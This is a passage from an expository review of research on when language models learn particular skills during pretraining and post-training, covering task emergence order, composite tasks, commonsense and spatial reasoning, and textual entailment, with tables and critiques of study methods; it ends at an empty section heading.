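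Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a similar regularity in tasks. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that combine simple operations. They tested ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints of each from up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models had to write answers that matched the reference exactly. A task "emerged" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80 percent in the main comparison.

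The order was roughly as follows. Tasks in the same row emerged at similar points, and their order varied between models.

| Place in the order | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Early | Resolving simple references, extracting stated facts, changing case | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? → Alice |
| Middle | Changing the form of a word | run → running |
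| Later | Simple logic, world knowledge, translation | Afghanistan → Kabul |
| Last | Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many composite tasks | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 → 28 |

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

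where n is the number of tasks and dᵢ is the difference between a task's two ranks. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except for one pair of neighbours, ρ is 0.9. Across the 45 pairs of models, the average was 0.81 and the range was 0.64 to 0.93. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models of the same size, had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber's training data was mostly natural language and Crystal's was oriented towards code. The lowest value was for the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model.

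The agreement depends heavily on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching 80 percent of a model's own best score on the task, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They argue that a relative threshold can be almost meaningless for a weak model. If its best accuracy on a task is 10 percent, the task "emerges" at 8 percent. The objection is fair, but the fixed threshold probably exaggerates the agreement. Any task that never reaches it ties for last place, so two models that fail the same hard tasks look more alike even if they learned everything else in different orders. The models clearly share the order in which tasks become usable, but the study offers much less support for a shared order in which models begin to learn them.

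Some of the tests are also too short to show precisely when a single task emerges. Each of the three basic logic tasks has only 12 true-or-false questions. A model that guessed would get at least 10 right, enough to pass the threshold, about 2 percent of the time. Over 20 independent attempts, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. Real checkpoints aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate. The overall ordering is more robust, since the average correlation was still 0.79 when the team required accuracy to stay above 80 percent for three checkpoints in a row.

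### Whether parts come before wholes

Composite tasks let researchers check whether a model masters the parts of a problem before the whole. In one composite, the model must give the *-ing* form of a verb in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". Its two parent tasks are changing "run" to "running" and changing single letters from lower to upper case. The answers "running" and "RUN" both score zero on the composite. The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works.

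| Tokens seen | Capitals | *-ing* forms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 billion | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| 300 billion | 99% | 96% | 85% |

With an 80 percent threshold, the tasks emerge at 100, 200 and 300 billion tokens, so the parent tasks come before the composite. Liu and colleagues found this order in 54 of 76 composite cases, counting ties as consistent with it. The composite emerged before one of its parents in 19 cases and before both in 3.

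All three of those reversals involved finding a first letter. One likely reason is that some of these composites have shortcuts. For example, one task asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation, and its printed example is "hello", with the answer "h" for "hola". A model could get this right by copying the first letter of "hello".

The 54 cases are weaker evidence for composition than they seem, because arithmetic partly explains why the composite comes after its parts. If a model gets each of two parts right 85 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and combining the parts adds no difficulty, it will get both right only about 72 percent of the time. The composite will therefore pass 80 percent later than its parts. The invented scores at 200 billion tokens would be more informative. Two parts at 98 and 90 percent should give about 88 percent together, so a score of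 60 percent would mean that combining them was itself difficult.

Another result in the same study does suggest that composite tasks have something in common beyond their parts. For each task, the team averaged a model's internal activations over prompts it had answered correctly. They then predicted each composite task's accuracy curve during training from the curves of tasks with similar activations. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. When the team predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose for every model, by 13.5 percentage points overall. The method needs a model that can already solve the composite task, because it uses activations only from correct answers.

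Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, studied whether models can compose facts. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which requires the year (1984) and then the host (the United States). This question would be a poor test because Johansson's name appears near "United States" in many documents, so a model could simply associate the two. Yang and colleagues removed such questions and required the model to answer without writing the intermediate step.

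One study tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B on questions that require combining two facts. The model's training data is public, which made it possible to confirm that the name in each question and the answer had never appeared together in a training sequence. In 110 cases, the model knew both facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing. It answered the combined question in only 13 of those cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to combine facts it has never seen combined, but in this test knowing both facts was rarely enough.

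Much of this difficulty comes from combining the facts without writing anything down. When GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, knew both facts, it answered 7.6 percent of the combined questions correctly if it had to answer directly and 92.8 percent if it could write out the steps. A test that allows a base model only a short answer can therefore miss an ability that appears when the model writes out its reasoning.

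### Which benchmarks keep rising

The tasks in these studies are deliberately small. *ZGCM-1* instead reports scores on standard benchmarks for 54 pretraining checkpoints, from 0.04 trillion to 4.19 trillion tokens. The developers kept the test settings fixed and did no finetuning before testing. The table shows percentage scores averaged over groups of five neighbouring checkpoints. The last column gives the share of the total gain achieved by about 2.5 trillion tokens.

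| Benchmark | Content | Start | About 1.0T | About 2.5T | End | Gain by 2.5T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92% |
| CSQA | Everyday knowledge | 19.0 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 93% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 24.8 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 88% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 24.6 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 86% |
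| WinoGrande | Pronoun-style puzzles | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 84% |
| PIQA | Practical everyday tasks | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 76% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 96% |
| Minerva Math | Harder mathematics | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 82% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Word problems with changed details | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 76% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 76% |

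Every score rose, and most of the gain came before 2.5 trillion tokens. The developers note that code and the harder mathematics kept improving while MMLU and some other benchmarks slowed. In the last 1.7 trillion tokens, HumanEval gained 7.1 points and GSM-Symbolic 14.8, compared with 2.6 for MMLU. The developers took this unevenness as a reason to move on to mid-training.

The table gives little support to the idea that models learn knowledge first and reasoning later. Scores on GSM8K, which requires several steps of arithmetic, levelled off more than those on any other benchmark. PIQA, which mostly tests everyday knowledge, still had about a quarter of its gain to come at 2.5 trillion tokens, much like HumanEval.

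The small test sets make finer comparisons unreliable. The developers used 1,425 questions from MMLU and 1,004 from HellaSwag, but only 50 to 200 from each of the other benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic, Minerva Math and OpenBookQA had 50 each, so each question counts for two points, and the late gain of 14.8 points on GSM-Symbolic amounts to seven or eight questions. For a score of 64 percent on 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 points. Averaging five checkpoints reduces some of the noise from variation between them, but not the error from the choice of questions, because all five were tested on the same ones.

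The data also changed during the run. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the developers presented general text in order of increasing lexical complexity, with code and mathematics mixed in separately. After that, they raised the shares of code and mathematics and added reasoning data. HumanEval scores may have kept rising because the model was seeing more code, rather than because programming skill naturally develops late. The developers claim only that the curves describe this run.

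### Training on formal logic before language

If some tasks depend on others, changing what a model learns first should change how quickly it learns the rest. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on symbolic proofs before any English. They collected 247 rules of logic, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P, and had a program build proofs by working backwards from a conclusion. The model had to write the next step of a proof, given the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far.

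After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, they discarded the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and kept the other weights. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For comparison, they trained one model on English alone and two others that began with bracket-matching patterns or simple algorithms such as sorting. All the models had about 254 million parameters.

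Starting with logic barely changed the model's perplexity, but it considerably raised scores on 17 tasks taken from the suite that Liu and colleagues had built. Final perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 11.07, compared with 11.18 for the model trained only on English. On the tasks, the model that started with logic averaged 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for English alone, 80.3 percent for brackets and 76.8 percent for algorithms.

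Cheng and colleagues also calculate that their model reached 80 percent with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the ordinary model. This figure is hard to interpret, since the ordinary model finished below 80 percent. The choice of tasks may also favour the models with symbolic training, because the team kept only tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80 percent. That rule would exclude any task on which only the ordinary model did so.

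The results suggest that early practice with abstract structure can speed up later learning from text, but the main comparison uses only one training run for each small model. The 17 tasks cover string operations, word forms, reading comprehension and compositions of simple operations. Cheng and colleagues did not test reasoning in natural language, so it remains unknown whether starting with formal logic makes a model any better at drawing conclusions in English.

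## Commonsense and spatial reasoning

Yu and colleagues concluded that models can learn commonsense and spatial reasoning in pretraining, and their finetuned models improved little on either. Later studies mostly support this for commonsense, though large models may answer commonsense questions better once they have learned to reason in writing. Spatial reasoning includes two rather different abilities. Models seem to pick up everyday spatial knowledge, such as what fits inside what, from ordinary text. They are much worse at tracking positions through many steps, but both written reasoning and training on the task can improve their performance considerably.

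### What the commonsense tests ask

| Test | Item | Options (right answer first) | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Dry out wet shoes overnight. | Stuff them with newspaper / stuff them with plastic bags | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Priya lent Dana her umbrella because ___ had forgotten to bring one. | Dana / Priya | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | Where on a river could an upright cup catch water on a sunny day? | Waterfall / bridge / valley / pebble / mountain | 20% |

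The CommonsenseQA item paraphrases a real one, and the other two are illustrations in the style of the tests.

Comparing likelihoods suits a base model here. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for base models, points out that answering questions correctly becomes a goal only in post-training. The right answers to these items are also the more natural continuations, so a base model can favour them without treating the item as a test question. For the umbrella item, the tester can put each name in the blank and compare the probability of the words that follow, "had forgotten to bring one". The tester scores the same five words in both versions, so neither name gains an advantage from being shorter or more common.

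A high score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Newspaper and wet shoes probably appear together on many web pages of household tips, so a model could choose the right option from that association alone.

### Inference or association

In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT for 1 million steps on Wikipedia and books, then finetuned a series of checkpoints to judge whether statements such as "a robin can fly" are true. In the explicit test, the model also read two premises, that birds can fly and that a robin is a bird. In the implicit test, it read only that birds can fly and had to supply the fact that a robin is a bird. The table shows percent accuracy at some of the checkpoints.

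| Pretraining steps before finetuning | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| 50,000 | 96.5 | 81.4 |
| 150,000 | 99.2 | 86.0 |
| 500,000 | 93.3 | 85.9 |
| 950,000 | 94.5 | 89.4 |

BERT's scores on the explicit inference test clearly levelled off early in pretraining. They peaked 15 percent of the way through, but the exact position of the peak probably means little, since later scores moved between about 93 and 98 percent without a clear trend. Scores on the implicit test kept rising slowly, presumably because BERT was still learning facts such as that a robin is a bird. A model finetuned without any pretraining scored at chance on both tests, so the finetuning examples couldn't teach the task by themselves.

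Porada and colleagues then tested the checkpoints without finetuning. They added 20 general statements, such as "a bird can fly", to one pretraining batch, updated the model once, and measured how much the probability of a related statement h changed:

$$\log p(h\mid\theta_{\text{after}})-\log p(h\mid\theta_{\text{before}}).$$

Learning about birds should have made correct statements about robins more probable than false controls if BERT used the rule that members of a class share its properties, but it did not. Throughout the second half of pretraining, an update on "a bird can fly" raised the probability that a robin is a fish more than the probability that it is a bird. Porada and colleagues concluded that BERT acquires commonsense facts from words that occur together, not by inference.

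This test is demanding because one small change to the weights must carry over to related facts. A model that fails it might still combine two premises when both are in the prompt, as the finetuned checkpoints did in the explicit test. BERT is also tiny by current standards. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat commonsense scores as proof of reasoning.

### Commonsense scores after post-training

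Current base models do well on all three tests. Ettinger and colleagues tested several of them. They used lettered options for CommonsenseQA and PIQA, and compared the likelihoods of the completions for WinoGrande. The table shows percent accuracy, with GSM8K word problems included for contrast.

| Base model | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 72.1 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 48.2 |
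| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 78.3 | 87.3 | 56.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 75.3 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 79.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 82.3 | 85.6 | 90.3 | 80.6 |

Apertus 8B scores 27 points lower than Olmo 3 7B on word problems but about the same on commonsense. Whatever makes some base models better at arithmetic seems to do little for everyday knowledge. These scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining, since Olmo 3's mid-training included question answering and instructions. But ZGCM-1's CommonsenseQA score rose from chance to 68 percent during pretraining.

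Clean comparisons of models before and after post-training are scarce, partly because developers change their tests between stages. Ettinger and colleagues did not include PIQA, WinoGrande or CommonsenseQA in the tests they used after post-training. They did include MATH, a set of competition problems, on which the 32B base model scored 43.8 percent and its post-trained version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2 percent. On MMLU, which uses exam questions, the base model scored between 71 and 84 percent in four groups of subjects, and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 86.4 percent overall. The test settings also changed, and MMLU isn't a commonsense test, but the gain in mathematics was clearly much larger than the gain in knowledge.

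Post-training often teaches models to write out their reasoning, which helps more on some tasks than others. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers from 110 conference papers. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without.

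Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that chain-of-thought prompting had little or no benefit on PIQA, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, up to 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. These experiments varied only the prompt, and the models came from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length.

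In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training. They had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode off and on, then finetuned Qwen2.5 base models on one set of answers or the other. They did this separately with 1.3 million general prompts and 300,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average percent accuracy on WinoGrande, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MMLU's miscellaneous questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.

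| Model size | General data, plain answers | General data, with reasoning | Mathematics data, plain answers | Mathematics data, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.6 | 43.5 | 45.7 | 30.8 |
| 1.5B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| 3B | 72.0 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| 7B | 79.1 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 83.2 |
| 14B | 82.3 | 90.4 | 81.5 | 90.3 |

Finetuning on reasoning data raised the larger models' scores by 5 to 9 points, which partly contradicts the earlier pattern. The 14B model did as well after mathematical reasoning data as after general reasoning data, even though mathematics teaches a model very little about everyday situations. It must have had most of the relevant knowledge already, and finetuning probably taught it to use that knowledge by working through a question in writing. The smallest model scored below the 33 percent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed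 to produce a usable answer.

Two of the three tests rely on school knowledge, so some or all of the gain could be in something other than commonsense. Boizard and colleagues also compared two kinds of finetuning with each other, so the table doesn't show how much either improved on the base model.

Other comparisons of reasoning and direct answering give mixed results:

- **Factual recall.** *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that turning on GPT-5's thinking raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 20.1 to 41.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points.
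- **Social reasoning.** *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what people believe and intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on a second, and worse in most pairings on a third.
- **General knowledge.** *Post-Reasoning* (2026), summarizing a benchmark with 72 domains where thinking helps little or not at all, notes that it can even lower scores on simple questions.

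Only a weaker form of the original claim therefore holds. Models seem to learn most commonsense knowledge in pretraining, and later training sometimes helps a large model use it.

### A spatial problem worked through

ALERT's spatial score combined practical knowledge with tracking where things are. Even the spatial questions in bAbI, one of ALERT's sources, require little tracking. According to *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), they depend on only one or two sentences of the story and leave out diagonal relations. StepGame, a 2022 benchmark, includes diagonal relations, many more names and chains of up to ten steps. The model must choose one of nine relations, so guessing scores about 11 percent.

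A problem in the style of StepGame might read: "P is directly left of K. K is below M and to its right. T is above M, at 2 o'clock. W is below P. Where is T relative to P?" The solution has three steps, and W is a distraction. If each relation is one step on a grid, written as (right, up), then K is (1, 0) from P, M is (−1, 1) from K, and T is (1, 1) from M. Adding them gives

$$(1,0)+(-1,1)+(1,1)=(1,2).$$

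Both numbers are positive, so T is to the upper right of P.

The answer depends on StepGame's convention that every relation is exactly one step long. In ordinary English, the story implies that T is above P but not that T is to the right of P, because P could be only slightly left of K while K is far to the right of M. A model could therefore reason correctly about the words and still be marked wrong. Finetuning on StepGame would teach this convention along with any spatial skill, so a higher score wouldn't show whether the model had become better at spatial reasoning or had only learned the convention.

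### Where multistep tracking fails

In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) measured accuracy at each number of steps. They also tested a method in which the model extracted the relations from the story, a program placed the objects on a grid, and the model answered from a version of the grid showing only the relevant objects. The table shows percent accuracy.

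| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps, with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 62 | 36 | 27 | 82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.2 | 78.2 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99 | 92 | 79 | 58 | 84 |

All three models handle a single relation well but get much worse as the chain grows. Llama scored 62 percent on two steps, whereas independent errors on each step would have left it at about 86 percent. The grid results also suggest that the models struggle mainly to combine relations rather than to understand the sentences, since they extracted the relations accurately enough for the program to build a useful grid.

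Rajpal and colleagues also used ReSQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about people's descriptions of real-world scenes, which take at most two steps to answer. Working from the text, the models scored 77, 80 and 83 percent, in the order of the table. Their scores were much further apart on five-step StepGame problems, ranging from 36 to 79 percent. Qwen3 and GPT-5.1 are reasoning models and Llama 3.1 is not, so reasoning training may account for some of their lead on long chains. However, the three models also differ in size and pretraining, and Rajpal and colleagues did not test their base versions.

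Some evidence suggests that single-step and multistep problems rely on different parts of a model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the effects of damaging two internal pathways, one that it links to representing a scene and another that it links to applying symbolic rules. On one-step StepGame problems, damage to the scene pathway was much more harmful than damage to the rule pathway. On problems with five and nine steps, it was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as harmful. The undamaged model scored just 32.4 percent on five steps and 19.2 percent on nine, so damage to either pathway had less room to lower the scores on these longer problems.

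Results on maze tasks depend strongly on whether the model reasons in writing and how the prompt represents the maze. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, asked models to find a path through mazes described in text. On five-by-five grids, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none when asked for the path directly, but 78 percent when told to reason step by step first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning in writing, solved 86 percent when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but 34 percent when it showed the maze as rows of characters. Only the prompt changed between Haiku's two scores, so its near-zero score didn't mean that it lacked the ability.

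### Training on mazes and routes

Training on a spatial task can produce very large gains. *AlphaMaze* (2025) describes a language model that at first could not navigate text mazes. After supervised finetuning on step-by-step movement commands, it solved 86 percent, and reinforcement learning raised this to 93 percent. The initial failure is weak evidence that finetuning created the ability, given how much a change of prompt changed the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on synthetic mazes also does not show whether the model could handle mazes of a different size or in a different notation.

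Reinforcement learning achieved much less in Spatial-Gym, where a model acts step by step in an environment described in text. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, with no earlier supervised training on example solutions, raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only from 2.6 to 3.6 percent. One likely reason is that the model rarely succeeded, so there was little to reward. If it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time on every problem, about 81 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. AlphaMaze's model could already solve most of its mazes when reinforcement learning began.

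Transfer is the better test of whether a model has learned a spatial skill. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to follow walking directions described in text, answering with compass directions such as "northeast". They then tested it with relative directions such as "slightly left". After some initial supervised finetuning, the model chose the right action in 80.8 percent of steps on this test. Reinforcement learning with compass directions raised this to 91.8 percent, while further supervised finetuning with compass directions lowered it to 1.3 percent.

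The collapse looks more like a failure to change answer format than a loss of spatial ability. Guessing among the few permitted turns would score well above 1.3 percent, so the model was probably still giving compass directions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that supervised finetuning also generalizes when its data covers the methods that new problems require. Data with only compass answers does not cover them.

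The experiment with compass directions changed the permitted answers but not the layout. Chu and colleagues tested new places in a version that used images. Their reinforcement learning method reached 77.8 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for the previous best result. But that version also requires the model to recognize landmarks, and reinforcement learning improved its visual recognition, so the gain can't be credited to spatial reasoning alone.

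Everyday spatial knowledge and multistep spatial tracking seem to depend on training in different ways, but they aren't learned in entirely separate stages. Everyday spatial knowledge probably comes mostly from pretraining, like the rest of commonsense, though the evidence is indirect because PIQA and similar tests mix it with other knowledge. Multistep tracking requires chaining relations that models already handle one at a time, and post-training can make this much more reliable. Whether post-training teaches a new ability or elicits an existing one remains open. To settle this, researchers would need to test base and post-trained versions of the same model on both kinds of problem, with and without written reasoning, and on layouts unlike those in the training data.

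## Textual entailment

Textual entailment seems to have the best support of the three skills that Yu and colleagues credited mainly to finetuning, since scores rose in every finetuned model in ALERT and again in the companion study. Later work supports only a weaker claim, because models already acquire some ability to judge entailment in pretraining, though ordinary tests may not detect it until a model is large or has trained for a long time. Finetuning on labelled sentence pairs gives models practice at the task, but it also teaches shortcuts that raise scores without improving judgement.

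### Strict entailment and human judgement

An entailment item pairs a text, called the premise, with a statement, called the hypothesis. The model chooses one of three labels for the pair. The examples below come from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs based on image captions, and appear in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues. Their premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

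| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | One woman and two men make three |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | The premise gives no motive |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | She is selling them |

Logicians use a stricter definition, in which a sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the reverse, because John might have only one. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses this definition.

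Dataset labels follow a looser standard. By the strict definition, the third hypothesis above doesn't contradict the premise, since the woman could be offering sticks for sale without having sold any. Annotators assume an ordinary scene, but not always the same one. In ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item, one premise is that you could annex Cuba but "they" wouldn't like it, and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69 people called this a contradiction and 31 called it neutral. The majority label in ChaosNLI differs from the original label for 25 percent of its SNLI items and 32 percent of its items from MNLI, a similar collection with more varied text. These items are harder than average, so the rate for the full datasets is probably lower. Still, a model can lose points on such tests for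 giving an answer that many people would accept.

### Why early base models did badly

GPT-3, the largest OpenAI model of 2020, scored between 34 and 36 percent on the three rounds of ANLI when the prompt contained no solved examples. Random guessing would score 33 percent. ANLI is difficult because its writers tried to produce hypotheses that existing models would get wrong.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, showed that finetuning could raise entailment scores even without entailment data. They finetuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model from Google, on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. For the entailment tests, they trained a version without any entailment or paraphrase datasets. The table shows percent accuracy, with FLAN's scores averaged over several prompt templates.

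| Test | Guessing | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| ANLI round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 42.8 |
| CB | 33.3 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 79.9 |

In the 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues repeat the explanation from GPT-3's developers that entailment items are unlikely to occur naturally in pretraining text, so they make awkward prompts for a model that continues text. FLAN's prompts instead contained a natural question about whether the premise means that the hypothesis is true, and a list of the permitted answers.

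FLAN improved much less consistently on commonsense and pronoun tasks, beating LaMDA-PT on only three of the seven. Wei and colleagues note that these tasks already take the form of completing a sentence or paragraph, so instructions add little. ALERT found a similar contrast between entailment and commonsense. Yu and colleagues attributed it to which skills models can learn from plain text, but the form of the tasks may explain it just as well.

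Solved examples in the prompt also show a model what kind of answer to give, but they made almost no difference to LaMDA-PT's ANLI scores, so the form of the task can't fully explain its lower scores. When both models were given examples, FLAN still led by 2 to 5 points on ANLI and by 9 on RTE. The gap on CB was much larger, but that test is very small.

The comparison also varies both the finetuning and the prompts, because LaMDA-PT received prompts written for GPT-3 while FLAN received instructions. FLAN's finetuning data also included reading comprehension tasks closely related to entailment, such as yes-or-no questions about a passage. The results therefore show that a large model can improve at entailment without training on entailment datasets, but not whether it learned something from related tasks or only became better at using skills it had from pretraining.

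Model size mattered too. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered the average score on tasks left out of finetuning. But ALERT's 1.3-billion-parameter model improved on entailment, most likely because its finetuning data included a very large amount of entailment data.

### Reading entailment from sentence probabilities

Ordinary text could teach entailment indirectly, even if it rarely contains labelled sentence pairs. People seldom write "I have two cats. I have a cat," because the second sentence adds nothing. A model that predicts text well should therefore assign that sentence a low probability. Merrill and colleagues turned this observation into a test that requires no labels or finetuning.

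The test assumes that speakers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. Suppose that a speaker with beliefs w has already said x. The probability of saying y next is then

$$p(y\mid x,w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\alpha\, I(y\mid x;w)-c(y)\big),$$

where I is the information that y adds for a listener who has heard x, α is the weight that the speaker gives to information, and c(y) is the cost of saying y, such as its length. If x entails y, then y adds no information. Ending the text adds none either, so the speaker's choice between saying y and stopping depends only on their costs. The same is true of a speaker who has just said y and considers repeating it. Entailment therefore implies that

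$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\mathrm{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\mathrm{end})},$$

where xy means x followed by y, and "end" marks the end of the text.

Suppose speakers are 1,000 times as likely to stop as to repeat themselves (the numbers here are invented). After "I have two cats", they would also be 1,000 times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat", so the two sides are equal. But they might be only 10 times as likely to stop as to add "One is orange", because that is new information. The left side is then 100 times the right, which correctly indicates no entailment.

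Equality doesn't guarantee entailment, although the 2022 paper presents the equation as an exact test. When y adds information, situations where y is true raise the left side and those where it is false lower it, and these effects can cancel. The researchers later warned in an erratum that the test can wrongly indicate entailment for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

The theory also describes an ideal model that knows the true probability of every text. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text the test would need if those probabilities came from counting sentences in a corpus. Four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula depends on how often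 a sentence follows itself. Such repetition is rare, so ordinary training does little to teach a model to estimate its probability well. The test worked better than chance on simple models trained on an artificial language with seven possible utterances, but the researchers doubted that it would work on real models.

### The test on real models

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) applied the test to real language models, including the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families. It scored each pair by taking the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right. In theory, entailed pairs should score near zero and other pairs should score higher. On four standard datasets, entailed pairs instead tended to have the higher scores. With the sign reversed, the test separated the two groups well above chance, though far from perfectly.

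The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text better. It also improved over the pretraining of Pythia-12B, rising sharply on three of the four datasets at around 1 billion tokens. The result was broadly similar when the researchers left out contradictions, so it doesn't depend only on contradictory sentences being improbable. On artificial sentences built to test particular constructions, the reversed test worked for passives and for "all" and "some", but the original version worked better for "and" and "or".

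To find out why the test was reversed, the researchers looked for sentences in ordinary text that followed from the five sentences before them. After checking by hand, they found that such sentences made up 0.24 percent of the Wikipedia sample and 1.88 percent of a news collection. They calculated that speakers who always avoid redundancy would produce far fewer. Many of the entailed sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. One restaurant review listed what was wrong with the oysters and then called them disappointing. The researchers suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so people often say both. This could account for the reversal, but it doesn't yet explain why the direction differs between constructions.

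These figures also qualify the argument that entailment pairs rarely occur in natural text, since this is true of labelled pairs but not of sentences that follow from their context. If OPT's 180 billion training tokens contained such sentences at the Wikipedia rate, and a sentence averaged 25 tokens, OPT was trained on about 17 million of them, roughly 30 times the number of e-SNLI examples in ALERT's finetuning data. The estimate is crude, and the training data did not label these sentences.

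The test may partly measure word overlap rather than entailment, because a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is often both more probable as a continuation and more likely to be entailed. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a length baseline, which doesn't rule this out. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the view that next-word prediction teaches a model nothing about entailment, especially as they tested OPT.

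### Entailment scores during pretraining

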